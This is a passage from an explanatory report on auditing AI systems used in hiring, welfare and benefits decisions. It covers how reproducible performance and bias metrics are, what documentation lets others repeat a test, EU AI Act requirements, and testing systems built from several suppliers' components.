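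The law has also been weakly enforced. New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells such bias audits. He called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

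The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a Comptroller's newsletter republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Since employers decide for themselves whether a tool counts, a missing audit could mean that a company is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or gives the tool's score slightly too little weight for the law to apply. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this ambiguity. The agency has since become generally more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

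Employers could close much of the gap by publishing selection rates for each stage and for the whole process, from application to offer. The stage rates would show where a disparity arose, which would address vendors' possible objection that the overall rate reflects recruiters' decisions outside the vendors' control. The overall rate would still matter because applicants have more reason to care about whether they get an offer than about how much of a disparity the vendor caused.

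### After the tool gives its score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score from 1 to 20 and then decide whether to send an investigator. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of these decisions and interviewed the staff. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20% if the scores alone had determined the decisions, but was 9% with the staff deciding. The staff said they considered a family's whole situation and made allowances for what the tool could not take into account.

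Testing the tool alone would therefore have overstated the disparity that families experienced. The 20% figure is calculated, not observed, because the county never let the tool decide by itself. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were better. To establish that, the county would need to know how many children in each group it investigated needlessly and how many it left in danger, but it seldom learns what happened in homes that nobody visited.

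Amsterdam had the opposite experience with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for closer investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes the project. The model used 15 characteristics of an applicant, and the city deliberately left out nationality and gender. In tests it still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The developers reweighted the training data until the gap had largely closed, and in 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications.

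The model was biased again in the pilot, but in a new direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The developers had balanced the model on past investigations, and the mix of people who applied during the pilot was different. A short pilot also produces few wrongly flagged people in each group, so chance may explain part of the change. The model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

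## What makes a performance metric reproducible?

An auditor can't interpret a change like the one in Amsterdam without knowing how much the measurement itself varies. GAO wants metrics to be precise, consistent and reproducible, but does not define those words.

### Three requirements

A precise metric leaves no choices to the person who calculates it. "The benefits office's false positive rate" is imprecise because it could mean the 12.2% of correct claims that the software picks from real scans or the 2.2% that the caseworker then refuses. A measurement must also be precise in the sense of having a small margin of error, because even a well-defined rate is of little use if it could be off by 10 points.

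A consistent metric is calculated by the same procedure every time and for every group. If the office counted payslips one year and claims the next, it could not tell whether the software had improved. In GAO's audit questions, "consistent" instead means consistent with the agency's goals. An auditor should check both, since an office can calculate an irrelevant figure the same way for years.

A metric is reproducible if a different team, working from the documentation, gets the same result within a stated margin. Repeatability is easier to achieve because it only requires the same team to get the same result again with the same set-up. Suppose an analyst's program skips claims with missing pages, and the written description of the test doesn't mention this. The analyst gets a recall of 80% every time. A second team follows the description, includes those claims and gets 74%. The result is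 repeatable but not reproducible, and an auditor who only watched the analyst rerun the program would not notice the problem.

A reproducible number can still measure the wrong thing. As *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) puts it, "a repeatable but wrong model remains wrong". Any competent team could reproduce the office's 80% recall with hand-typed incomes, but recall with real scans would still be 70%. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure.

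### Rewriting "fair and accurate"

A contract might require that "the system shall be fair and accurate". Two teams could test that requirement honestly and reach opposite conclusions. The benefits office could replace it with this:

| Element | Requirement for the software, before the caseworker's review |
|---|---|
| Metrics and limits | Recall of at least 75%, a false positive rate of at most 5%, and a gap of at most 5 points between the false positive rates for claimants born abroad and born in the country |
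| Population | All income-related claims received in 2025, except those withdrawn before a decision |
| Data version | Test set 3, which contains 4,000 claims drawn at random from that population and frozen on 1 March 2026 |
| Threshold | 0.7, where a score of exactly 0.7 does not count as picked |
| Unit of analysis | One claim, so a person who claims twice counts twice |
| Procedure | Run the original scans through the document reader, risk model and threshold, then compare the picks with the agreed verdict of two investigators |
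| Margin | Another team must get within 0.5 points on the same claims, and the whole 95% confidence interval must meet each limit |

The last row contains two margins because a test can be repeated in two ways. A second team that tests the same 4,000 claims should get almost the same result, so a margin of half a point is enough. A team that draws 4,000 other claims from the same population would get a somewhat different result even if nobody made a mistake, so the margin there is the confidence interval.

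The second margin makes the requirement stricter. With about 400 misstated claims in the test set, measured recall would have to reach about 79% before the office could be confident of meeting its 75% target. The office's first test had only 100 misstated claims, so its 80% recall has a margin of about 8 points either way and does not establish that the office met the target.

If many people claim more than once, the office should calculate the interval by resampling people rather than claims. Two claims from one person often go wrong for the same reason, such as an employer's unusual payslip, so resampling claims would make the interval too narrow.

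### Why the same test gives different results

The first source of variation is training. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its training examples. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model six times with the same data, changing only the seed. On recordings similar to the training data, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. They differed by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, so testing only on the first collection would have missed this variation.

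The random seed used in training matters when a vendor retrains a model, or when a developer tries two training methods once each and claims that one is better. It doesn't affect the result when a second team reruns a test on a finished model.

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, so the result also depends on which cases are selected. Testing on more cases reduces this variation. Reducing the 8-point margin of error on the office's recall to 2 points would take about 1,540 misstated claims, or 15,400 claims in total if one in ten is misstated.

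People also disagree about the right answers. Suppose the investigators wrongly recorded 2% of the office's 900 correct claims as misstated. That would add 18 claims to the 100 misstated ones, and the software would pick only one or two of the 18 if they resembled the other correct claims. Measured recall would fall from 80% to about 69%, although the software had not changed. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports a real case in which a customer service benchmark marked some correct answers as wrong, which made AI agents look overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent's score for predicting its own success improved.

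Prompt wording affects how language models perform. Researchers at Princeton University ran 14 models more than 500 times on benchmarks and found that agents often coped with real faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but could fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. The office could measure this effect by writing ten versions of an instruction and reporting the range of results. A single score for the best version would be a poor guide to how the model responds to staff who phrase things their own way.

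Errors in scoring code can change scores by more than the differences a test is meant to detect. Correcting the grading of CORE-Bench, for example, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17 points. Automated scoring can also miss faults in the test itself. When the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested language models that recommend homes, its staff had to read the raw data to find invented content and broken prompt templates, according to NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

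Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so their scores also vary from run to run, by up to 6 points in the study that Liu and Han cited. The problem is worse for claims about repeated success. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five runs of a five-run test, and that result could suggest that it never fails. Its chance of succeeding 60 times in a row is about 0.2%.

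*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) measured the error in such extrapolations. With five trials per task, simple estimates of success over 60 attempts were off by 13 to 15 points on average. A second method, which first estimated how success rates vary across tasks, reduced the error to between 1 and 7 points. The simple method did better on two of the datasets when the number of attempts was no larger than the number of trials, so the second method is mainly useful for extrapolation.

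### When the arithmetic changes

Setting a language model to always choose the most probable word removes the deliberate randomness, but results can still differ because computers round numbers. On most computers, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two the program adds first. Large models add millions of numbers on graphics processors (GPUs), and the order can depend on the hardware and the workload. If two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, which can change the rest of the answer.

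*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). It found that 32-bit arithmetic made results largely reproducible across these combinations, while faster 16-bit formats did not.

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) had a small language model make 204,204 yes-or-no predictions about individuals' income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, every decision on three GPUs matched a more exact reference calculation. With TF32, a faster setting that rounds numbers before multiplying them, 41 decisions changed on one GPU and 39 on another. Only about 22 decisions changed on both.

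That is about 1 decision in 5,000, too few to matter for an average. But a person on the wrong side of the threshold could get a different answer if the same model ran on a different machine. Some widely used software turns on TF32 by default on newer NVIDIA GPUs, so an agency may be using it without knowing.

### Updates by the vendor

A vendor can also change a model without changing its name. If the office then reran its test and got a different result, it would not know whether the model or its own procedure had changed. One precaution is to run the same few hundred claims every week and investigate when the answers change by more than they usually do between runs.

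NFHA used a language model to grade answers and warned that the evaluation would break if the vendor withdrew that model. Replacing the grading model could also shift every score, so a tester should first have both models grade the same answers and report the difference.

### What the whole system adds

All of these sources can affect a component test, but the tester can hold most of them fixed. At the benefits office, the same 1,000 claims, risk model and threshold should give the same picks every time, apart from rare rounding differences. If the office retrained the model or drew new claims, the result would vary, but the office could estimate that variation in advance.

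A system test adds conditions that the tester may not control. A web search returns different pages from one day to the next, and the office's requests may be batched with other customers'. Zhang and Chu found that, on one AMD GPU, a decision computed in an 8-bit format could depend on which other records were in the batch. Caseworkers' decisions also vary. To measure how often, the office could give the same 100 claims to two caseworkers, and to one of them again a month later.

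Richard and colleagues reported that teams of agents also vary from run to run. Better models may not solve this soon. Researchers at Princeton University compared models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that accuracy had risen steadily but overall reliability had improved only slightly.

A tester can separate these effects by changing one condition at a time and repeating each combination. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) ran the same prompts, including some from a bias benchmark, with and without search and over several runs. This design can show whether search changes the answers more than a rerun does.

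### Why bias metrics are harder to reproduce

A bias metric compares smaller groups, so it has a wider margin than a figure for everyone. Suppose a test includes 100 correct claims from one group and 1,000 from another, with false positive rates of 10% and 6%. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary between samples, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) = 0.031

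The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 6 points. The measured gap is 4 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points in the other direction to 10 points. The false positive rate for all 1,100 claims is 6.4%, with a margin of only 1.4 points.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Doubling the larger group to 2,000 would hardly change the margin, while reducing the margin to 2 points would require nearly 1,900 correct claims from the smaller group. An office with few claimants from a group may have to pool several years of claims, and the software may have changed during those years.

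The benefits office's own results show how much this depends on the metric.

| Gap between claimants born abroad and born in the country | Measured gap | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 13.9 points | 8 to 20 points |
| Miss rate | 25 points | 2 to 48 points |

The gap in false positive rates is smaller than the gap in miss rates but much better established, because it was measured on 900 correct claims instead of 100 misstated ones. The office can be confident that honest claimants born abroad face more reviews, but a second test might find almost no gap in miss rates.

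Chance can also produce a gap between the best and worst of several groups. Suppose five groups each have 100 correct claims and the same underlying false positive rate of 10%. The highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about 7 percentage points on average. An auditor who reported only that gap would wrongly find bias.

A small numerical change can also alter a pass or fail result when the measured gap is close to the limit. Zhang and Chu kept the model and data fixed and allowed a gap of up to 0.05 between groups. In one analysis that weighted people to represent the wider population, switching the arithmetic to TF32 moved the gap from 0.04999 to 0.0501 and turned a pass into a fail. Such arithmetic settings changed no verdicts in the unweighted tests planned in advance.

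Compressed formats had larger effects. One 8-bit version of a larger language model selected 54% of people in the employment task, up from 45% for the 32-bit version, and the gap between men and women fell from 5.7 points to 4.2. The 8-bit version passed where the 32-bit version had failed. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the threshold so that both versions selected the same number of people, the 8-bit version failed too. They therefore could not establish that it had become fairer.

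These reversals were predictable, which is the most useful finding for auditors. For the smaller language model and two simpler kinds of model, compressed set-ups changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval included the limit, and none of the other 43. An auditor who reports the interval therefore also shows which verdicts might change with different hardware or software.

### Identically trained models with different bias

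A confidence interval from one trained model does not show how much the result would change if the developer trained the model again. In the experiment by Ginjala and colleagues, the word error rate for Black speakers, the group the model served worst, varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds, while the usual interval for a single version was only 1.76 points wide.

The study also compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how much the model compresses the audio. In a balanced set of nine runs, the seed explained 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8.3%. For the gender and age gaps, compression explained about 90% of the variation.

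Training on more data reduced the seed's effect relative to compression. The seed mattered more than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of speech, but in only 6 of 30 with 960 hours of more varied speech. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that, when two systems are trained once each, a difference in the gap between ethnic groups divided by the overall error rate is worth reporting only if it exceeds 0.30. They caution that six runs are enough only for a rough estimate, and the study covered one family of models.

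*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues, 2023) traced variation in fairness between training runs mainly to the order of the training data, which had the largest effect on predictions for under-represented groups. Changing the data order in a single training pass could change a group's accuracy with a negligible effect on overall performance. A developer could therefore train a model many times and publish the run with the smallest gap between groups. An auditor should ask how many versions the developer trained and how it chose between them.

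Some systems vary less than this. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran an early-warning system and a bias correction with 20 seeds. The results for gender and residency were identical each time. For age, only the smallest category varied, and its false positive rate moved by no more than half a point. The correction selects which group to adjust by size, so the seed could not change that choice. A few repeated runs can show whether a system is stable enough for one run to suffice.

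### Current guidance on uncertainty

In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft guide with voluntary practices for choosing and running automated tests of language models and reporting their results. NIST accepted comments until 31 March, and international guidance published in July still cited the draft. According to Princeton's comment, the draft suggests reporting results for individual test items as well as totals, and distinguishes variation between runs from variation due to the choice of questions.

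The second document, AI 800-3, provides the statistics. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is expected performance on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider uncertainty interval because the benchmark contains only some of the possible questions. A clear difference between two models on a benchmark therefore may not show that one would be better on other questions of the same kind.

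Suppose one model answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly on every run, while another has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly each time. After ten runs, their margins would be roughly as follows:

| | Same 100 questions | All similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always right on the same 80 | 0 points | 8 points |
| 80% chance on every question | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

More runs improve the estimate only for the second model. The benefits office's risk model behaves like the first, so rerunning the same claims would not make its 80% recall a better estimate for other claims. The two kinds of failure also need different responses. The office could send a known set of difficult claims to a caseworker, but not if it can't predict which claims the model will get wrong.

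AI 800-3 recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks. In one comparison, models averaged about 83% on both table and logic questions, but their results were more consistent from run to run on the table questions. The method often gives narrower uncertainty intervals, but it relies on more assumptions about the data, which the tester has to check and disclose.

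The researchers at Princeton want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, not an option that testers weigh against cost. They ran each task five times, which is enough to reveal an unstable agent. But *Few Trials, Many Metrics* shows that simple estimates from five trials don't reliably predict a long series of successes. The number of runs should depend on the claim the tester wants to make.

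NFHA and 17 other organisations object that the draft gives too little guidance on discrimination. They want tests in areas such as housing and lending to report results separately for each protected group. Their objection is sound, because a tester could follow good statistical practice and still report only an average. NIST's figures for language model benchmarks also don't include the margin of error for a gap between two groups of claimants, so the tester has to calculate it separately.

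The US, eight other countries and the European Union have since agreed on advice for testers, set out in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says this was the network's first such document and was completed in July. The network recommends always scoring different models the same way, but lets testers adapt prompts when they want to find out the most a model can do. It also recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The advice covers only automated tests, not how to interpret their results.

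The network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to show that their evaluations are reproducible and valid, both within the test and in the outside world. For complete systems, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon in August, a framework intended to assess the real-world effects of AI, from statistical models to agents.

Zhang and Chu propose that auditors list the acceptable arithmetic settings before a test and report how far the verdict varies between them. Auditors would report this range separately from the confidence interval, because collecting more data narrows the interval but does not stop two machines from producing different results.

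### When fixed tests go stale

A frozen test is easy to repeat, but it becomes less informative over time. Developers may train a model on the questions, deliberately or because they are on the internet, and the model then scores higher than it would on new ones. A test can also become so easy that all the leading models get nearly full marks. The world also changes, and a participant in GAO's forum gave the example of a system trained on 2019 traffic data, which might have been useless in 2020 because the pandemic had greatly reduced traffic.

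One remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data that only the programme has, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Participation is voluntary. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has warned against drawing strong conclusions from the early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

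Keeping a test secret makes its results harder to check, because outsiders can't look for wrong answers in it or rerun it independently. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, calls replicable methods generally desirable but acknowledges that trade secrets cause a similar difficulty. A second institute could write its own secret questions by the same published procedure. If the two sets gave similar results, within the margin expected for different questions, that would support both results without revealing either set.

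Another remedy is to keep the procedure fixed and replace some of the cases. The benefits office could replace 1,000 of its 4,000 test claims each year and report results for old and new claims separately. If the vendor trained the model on the old claims, recall might rise on those but not on the new ones. If recall fell only on the new claims, people might have started to misstate their incomes in new ways.

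This would take the office about 4,000 hours a year if two investigators each spent two hours on every new claim. Even then, it would have only about 100 new misstated claims to compare with 300 old ones, so a difference in recall of less than 9 points could be due to chance.

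## What has to be written down so that others can repeat the test?

A second team can repeat a test only if it knows what the first team did, including choices that seemed too obvious to mention. To repeat a component test, it needs to know the exact version of the component, the data and the procedure. To repeat a system test, it also needs to know how the parts were connected and what conditions the people in the process worked under.

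### A record for the benefits office

A component record needs to include details about the data. GAO wants agencies to explain how they divided their data into training, development and testing sets, so that an outsider can check, for example, whether any test claims were also in the training data. It also wants them to explain why and how they generated artificial data or filled in missing values.

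A short record for the risk model could look like this (the details are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Risk model 2.3, with the hash of the model file |
| Purpose | Give each claim a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that a misstated income is more likely |
| Input | Monthly income in euros before tax, including overtime |
| Operating parameters | Threshold of 0.7, where exactly 0.7 does not count as picked; 32-bit arithmetic |
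| Training data | 20,000 claims decided between 2021 and 2023 |
| Test data | 1,000 investigated claims from 2024, none of them used in training; staff typed in the incomes |
| Test plan | Score every claim once, including those with missing pages, and compare the picks with the investigators' verdicts |
| Results, born in the country | Picked 68 of 80 misstated claims and 36 of 720 correct ones |
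| Results, born abroad | Picked 12 of 20 misstated claims and 34 of 180 correct ones |
| Known limits | No test with incomes from scans; too few misstated claims from people born abroad for a reliable miss rate |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The second team can use the hash to confirm that they have the same model.

The office records the results as counts so that a reader can calculate recall, precision or a selection-rate ratio, which "91% accuracy" alone would not allow.

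The system record refers to the component records and adds what they leave out:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parts | Document reader 4.1, risk model 2.3, threshold rule, review screen, caseworker |
| Connections | The reader sends monthly incomes in euros; if it takes longer than 60 seconds, the claim goes to staff |
| Configuration | Threshold of 0.7, chosen by the head of claims in January 2026 after trying 0.6 and 0.8 |
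| Test conditions | The same 1,000 claims as original scans, a fifth of them phone photographs |
| Human procedure | One caseworker with four years' experience, who saw the scores, reviewed 30 claims a day and could clear a claim without approval |
| Results, software | Picked 70 of 100 misstated claims and 110 of 900 correct ones |
| Results, whole process | Refused 60 of 100 misstated claims and 20 of 900 correct ones |
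| Failures | Recall below the required 75%; the reader missed decimal points |
| Corrections | Reader 4.2 fixes the decimal points; the office has not yet repeated the system test |

The connections between components are easy to forget because they don't belong to any one of them. If the record left out the 60-second limit, a second team might use 30 seconds and get different picks from the same reader and model.

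The human procedure is the hardest part to repeat. Another team will have a different caseworker, and its results may differ for that reason alone. Recording the first caseworker's experience, workload and access to scores helps the other team set up a similar test, but nobody can tell from a test with one caseworker how much caseworkers vary.

The last two rows keep people from attributing old results to a new system. The 70% recall was measured on a system with reader 4.1, and nobody knows the figure for 4.2. Recording failures also makes it harder for the office to run a test several times and report only the run that passed.

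An inexpensive way to check a record is to ask a colleague who took no part in the test to rerun it from the record. Every question the colleague has to ask reveals a gap in the record. The office should do this while the original testers are still available to answer. When GAO audited CISA's detector, its developers were no longer available.

### Model cards, system cards and bills of materials

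Organisations can use an existing format. GAO drew on two proposals from 2019. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and describe its intended use, its training and test data, and its performance, with separate results for different groups. Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed FactSheets, in which a supplier describes the purpose, performance, safety and security of an AI service. A service can contain several models, so a FactSheet can cover more of a system than a model card does.

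"System card" has two meanings. Gursoy and Kakadiaris proposed system cards in 2022 as scorecards for audits of AI used in public decisions. Their 56 criteria cover data, models, code and the whole system, and for each of these an auditor looks at development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. In the system cards that AI laboratories publish, a company reports its own tests of a new model, often together with the safeguards around it. These cards do not cover the systems that customers build on the model. If the benefits office built its document reader on a laboratory's model, the laboratory's card could not show how the reader handles payslips.

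A bill of materials is closer to a parts list. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes one as a nested inventory of the elements that make up software, which organisations use to find vulnerabilities and manage risks. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the latest official list for AI, which has 50 minimum elements. These are voluntary and add to the elements for ordinary software, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

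The G7 list sorts its elements into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Examples of elements |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the bill of materials, when, and with which tool |
| System | Components, version, data flow between components, intended application |
| Models | Version, producer, hash, training methods, known limitations |
| Datasets | Origin, hash, statistical properties, sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | Supporting software and hardware |
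| Security | Controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | Security metrics, uptime, response time |

This would help a second team a good deal, because the hashes identify the right files, including the test data, and the data flow shows how the components connect. But the performance cluster has no element for accuracy, error rates or differences between groups. The benefits office could complete all 50 elements without mentioning that its software misses 30% of misstated claims. That omission is reasonable in a document about cybersecurity, and is a problem only if a buyer mistakes the completed document for evidence that the system works.

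No single form would be enough for the office:

| Document | What the office would have to add |
|---|---|
| Model card | The document reader, the connections and the caseworker's procedure |
| FactSheet | Its own settings, claims and staff |
| Audit system card | The data and procedure behind each of the auditor's verdicts |
| Laboratory system card | Nearly everything about its own use of the model |
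| Bill of materials | Error rates, the threshold, test conditions and the caseworker's procedure |

The simplest solution is probably to use a bill of materials as the inventory, attach a card for each model, and write a separate report of the end-to-end test.

### How complete the documents are

Companies often publish much less than these forms ask for. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard compiled by university researchers, grades developers of large models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall does not mean that every developer disclosed less. Still, IBM's score is strong evidence that such disclosure is possible.

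Developers document systems less thoroughly than models. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, examined 30 AI agents. Only four had a system card for the agent itself, and 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. A developer may have documented the underlying model well, but a model's results can change considerably once it becomes part of an agent, as the experiments with scaffolds showed.

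Both indexes measure what outsiders can see. A company with a low score may have excellent internal records, which would be enough for an auditor with access but useless to a customer or independent researcher.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require many of these records for high-risk systems. The benefits office's software would probably qualify, because the Act lists decisions about eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use.

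The provider has to write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and then keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 11*. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to create. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, and several items match the two specimen records:

- how software components feed into each other, and how the provider used or changed tools from third parties;
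- the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts;
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
- the expected overall accuracy, and the accuracy for specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used;
- an explanation of why the metrics are appropriate, and a description of relevant changes over the system's lifetime.

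The signature gives an auditor someone to question. If the office also dated its test plan, the two dates could show whether it set its 75% recall target before or after it saw the results.

This documentation is for authorities and the bodies that check conformity, not for the public. The provider must keep it available to national authorities for ten years, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. Customers get the instructions for use, which must declare the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics under the European Commission's *Article 15*. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. A vendor could therefore truthfully declare that the benefits office's software is 86% accurate with real scans, even though a rule that picked no claims would be 90% accurate. Whether a declaration without recall would satisfy the Act depends on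 how authorities read "relevant".

High-risk systems must also record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these logs to help identify risks and substantial modifications and to support monitoring. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the results. For other systems, it does not expressly require a log of what one component passes to the next. If the benefits office logged the picks but not the incomes that the reader extracted, nobody could later tell whether a wrong pick came from a misread payslip.

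According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If a claimant appealed after nine months, the log of the claim might already have been deleted, even though the test reports still existed. An office whose appeals regularly take a year would have trouble arguing that six months was suitable.

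Privacy rules can also make a bias test harder to repeat. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, allows organisations to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias when other data is not enough. But they may not give other parties access to the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. If the office compared error rates by ethnic origin, a second team apparently could not rerun the comparison on the same records. The office could keep the anonymous counts, which would let others check the calculation but not whether staff had put each claimant in the right group.

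### When the duties apply

The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start applying in August 2026.

| Type of system | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
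| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a change |

If the benefits office started using its software in 2026 and didn't change the design, it could wait until August 2030 to meet the duties. Replacing the document reader in 2028 might count as a significant change and make the duties apply sooner. The rule could therefore discourage an agency from fixing a component it knows is poor.

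The European Union attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the authorities to supervise the rules. Following an officially recognised standard is voluntary, but a provider that does so is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

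One standard, EN 18286, is now ready. It covers quality management, including an organisation's procedures for governance, documentation and control over a system's lifetime. CEN-CENELEC announced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained official recognition on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

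The announcement is too enthusiastic as far as testing is concerned. A quality management standard can ensure that the benefits office has a procedure for writing and approving test reports, but it doesn't specify whether to measure recall on scans or on hand-typed incomes. A separate draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness, according to guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. That standard was still in development in October. So was the one on risk management, which the standards bodies had sent to their members for comment in May as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Until such standards are ready, each provider has to describe its own way of meeting the requirements, and two providers of similar software may measure accuracy differently.

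### A complete record of the wrong test

GAO wants system documentation "to provide transparency over its performance". The record for the risk model can fail to do this even though it has an entry for every item, because a reader who looked only at the results would not learn that the test used hand-typed incomes instead of scans.

More documentation would not necessarily help. The office could add the hash of every file and the name of every typist without making the test any more suitable. A long record may even be harder to use, because readers can more easily miss the one line that matters. Annex IV partly addresses this problem by requiring an explanation of why the metrics are appropriate. Here, though, recall is an appropriate metric and the problem is the inputs, so the office should also have to explain how its test conditions differ from normal use.

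An outsider could find this fault only because of the record. The entry for the test data includes the words "staff typed in the incomes", and an auditor who noticed them would know which test to ask for next. If the office had kept only the 80% figure, the auditor would have had no reason to doubt it and no way to repeat the test. GAO could likewise criticise the timing of CISA's tests because the reports it examined had dates on them.

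The reply is right about what records make possible, but somebody still has to read them with the actual use in mind. The office could make that easier by putting the known limits next to the headline result instead of at the end. "80% recall, not tested with scans" is only four words longer than "80% recall", and it would have shown the office that the figure did not measure the performance of its whole claims process.

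## Who can test the whole when the parts belong to different organisations?

So far the benefits office has controlled all its components. Suppose instead that it buys the software from a small firm, which trained the risk model itself but built the document reader on an AI laboratory's language model. The firm is an integrator, an organisation that builds a system from components made by others. The firm sends scans to the laboratory's servers and gets text back, but can't inspect the model. The laboratory doesn't see what the firm does with the text.

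### What each organisation can test

| | Can test | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The model, with full access to its weights and training data | That customers use it for suitable tasks and check its output |
| Software firm | The reader, risk model and threshold, on sample claims | The laboratory's account of how it trained the model, and that the office's claims resemble the samples |
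| Benefits office | The whole process, with its own claims and caseworkers | Both suppliers' accounts of what is inside |

Only the office can test the whole process, but it knows the least about the parts. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about users, who best understand how they will use an AI system but may not know about limitations developers found earlier. In hiring, employers depend on vendors but lack the tools to assess how a model was trained, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026).

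An end-to-end test would show the office that recall is 70%, but not why. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe this as a gap between two kinds of audit. Model audits leave out what other components do to the model's inputs and outputs, while audits of a finished application can detect a problem but often can't find its cause.

The paper illustrates this with an invented example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside company's classifier labels the case a crisis. The chatbot's language model then writes a response to a crisis, and the system files a formal report. Each component may have done its job, but together they have turned a moment of stress into a workplace case. The paper doesn't measure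 how often such things happen.

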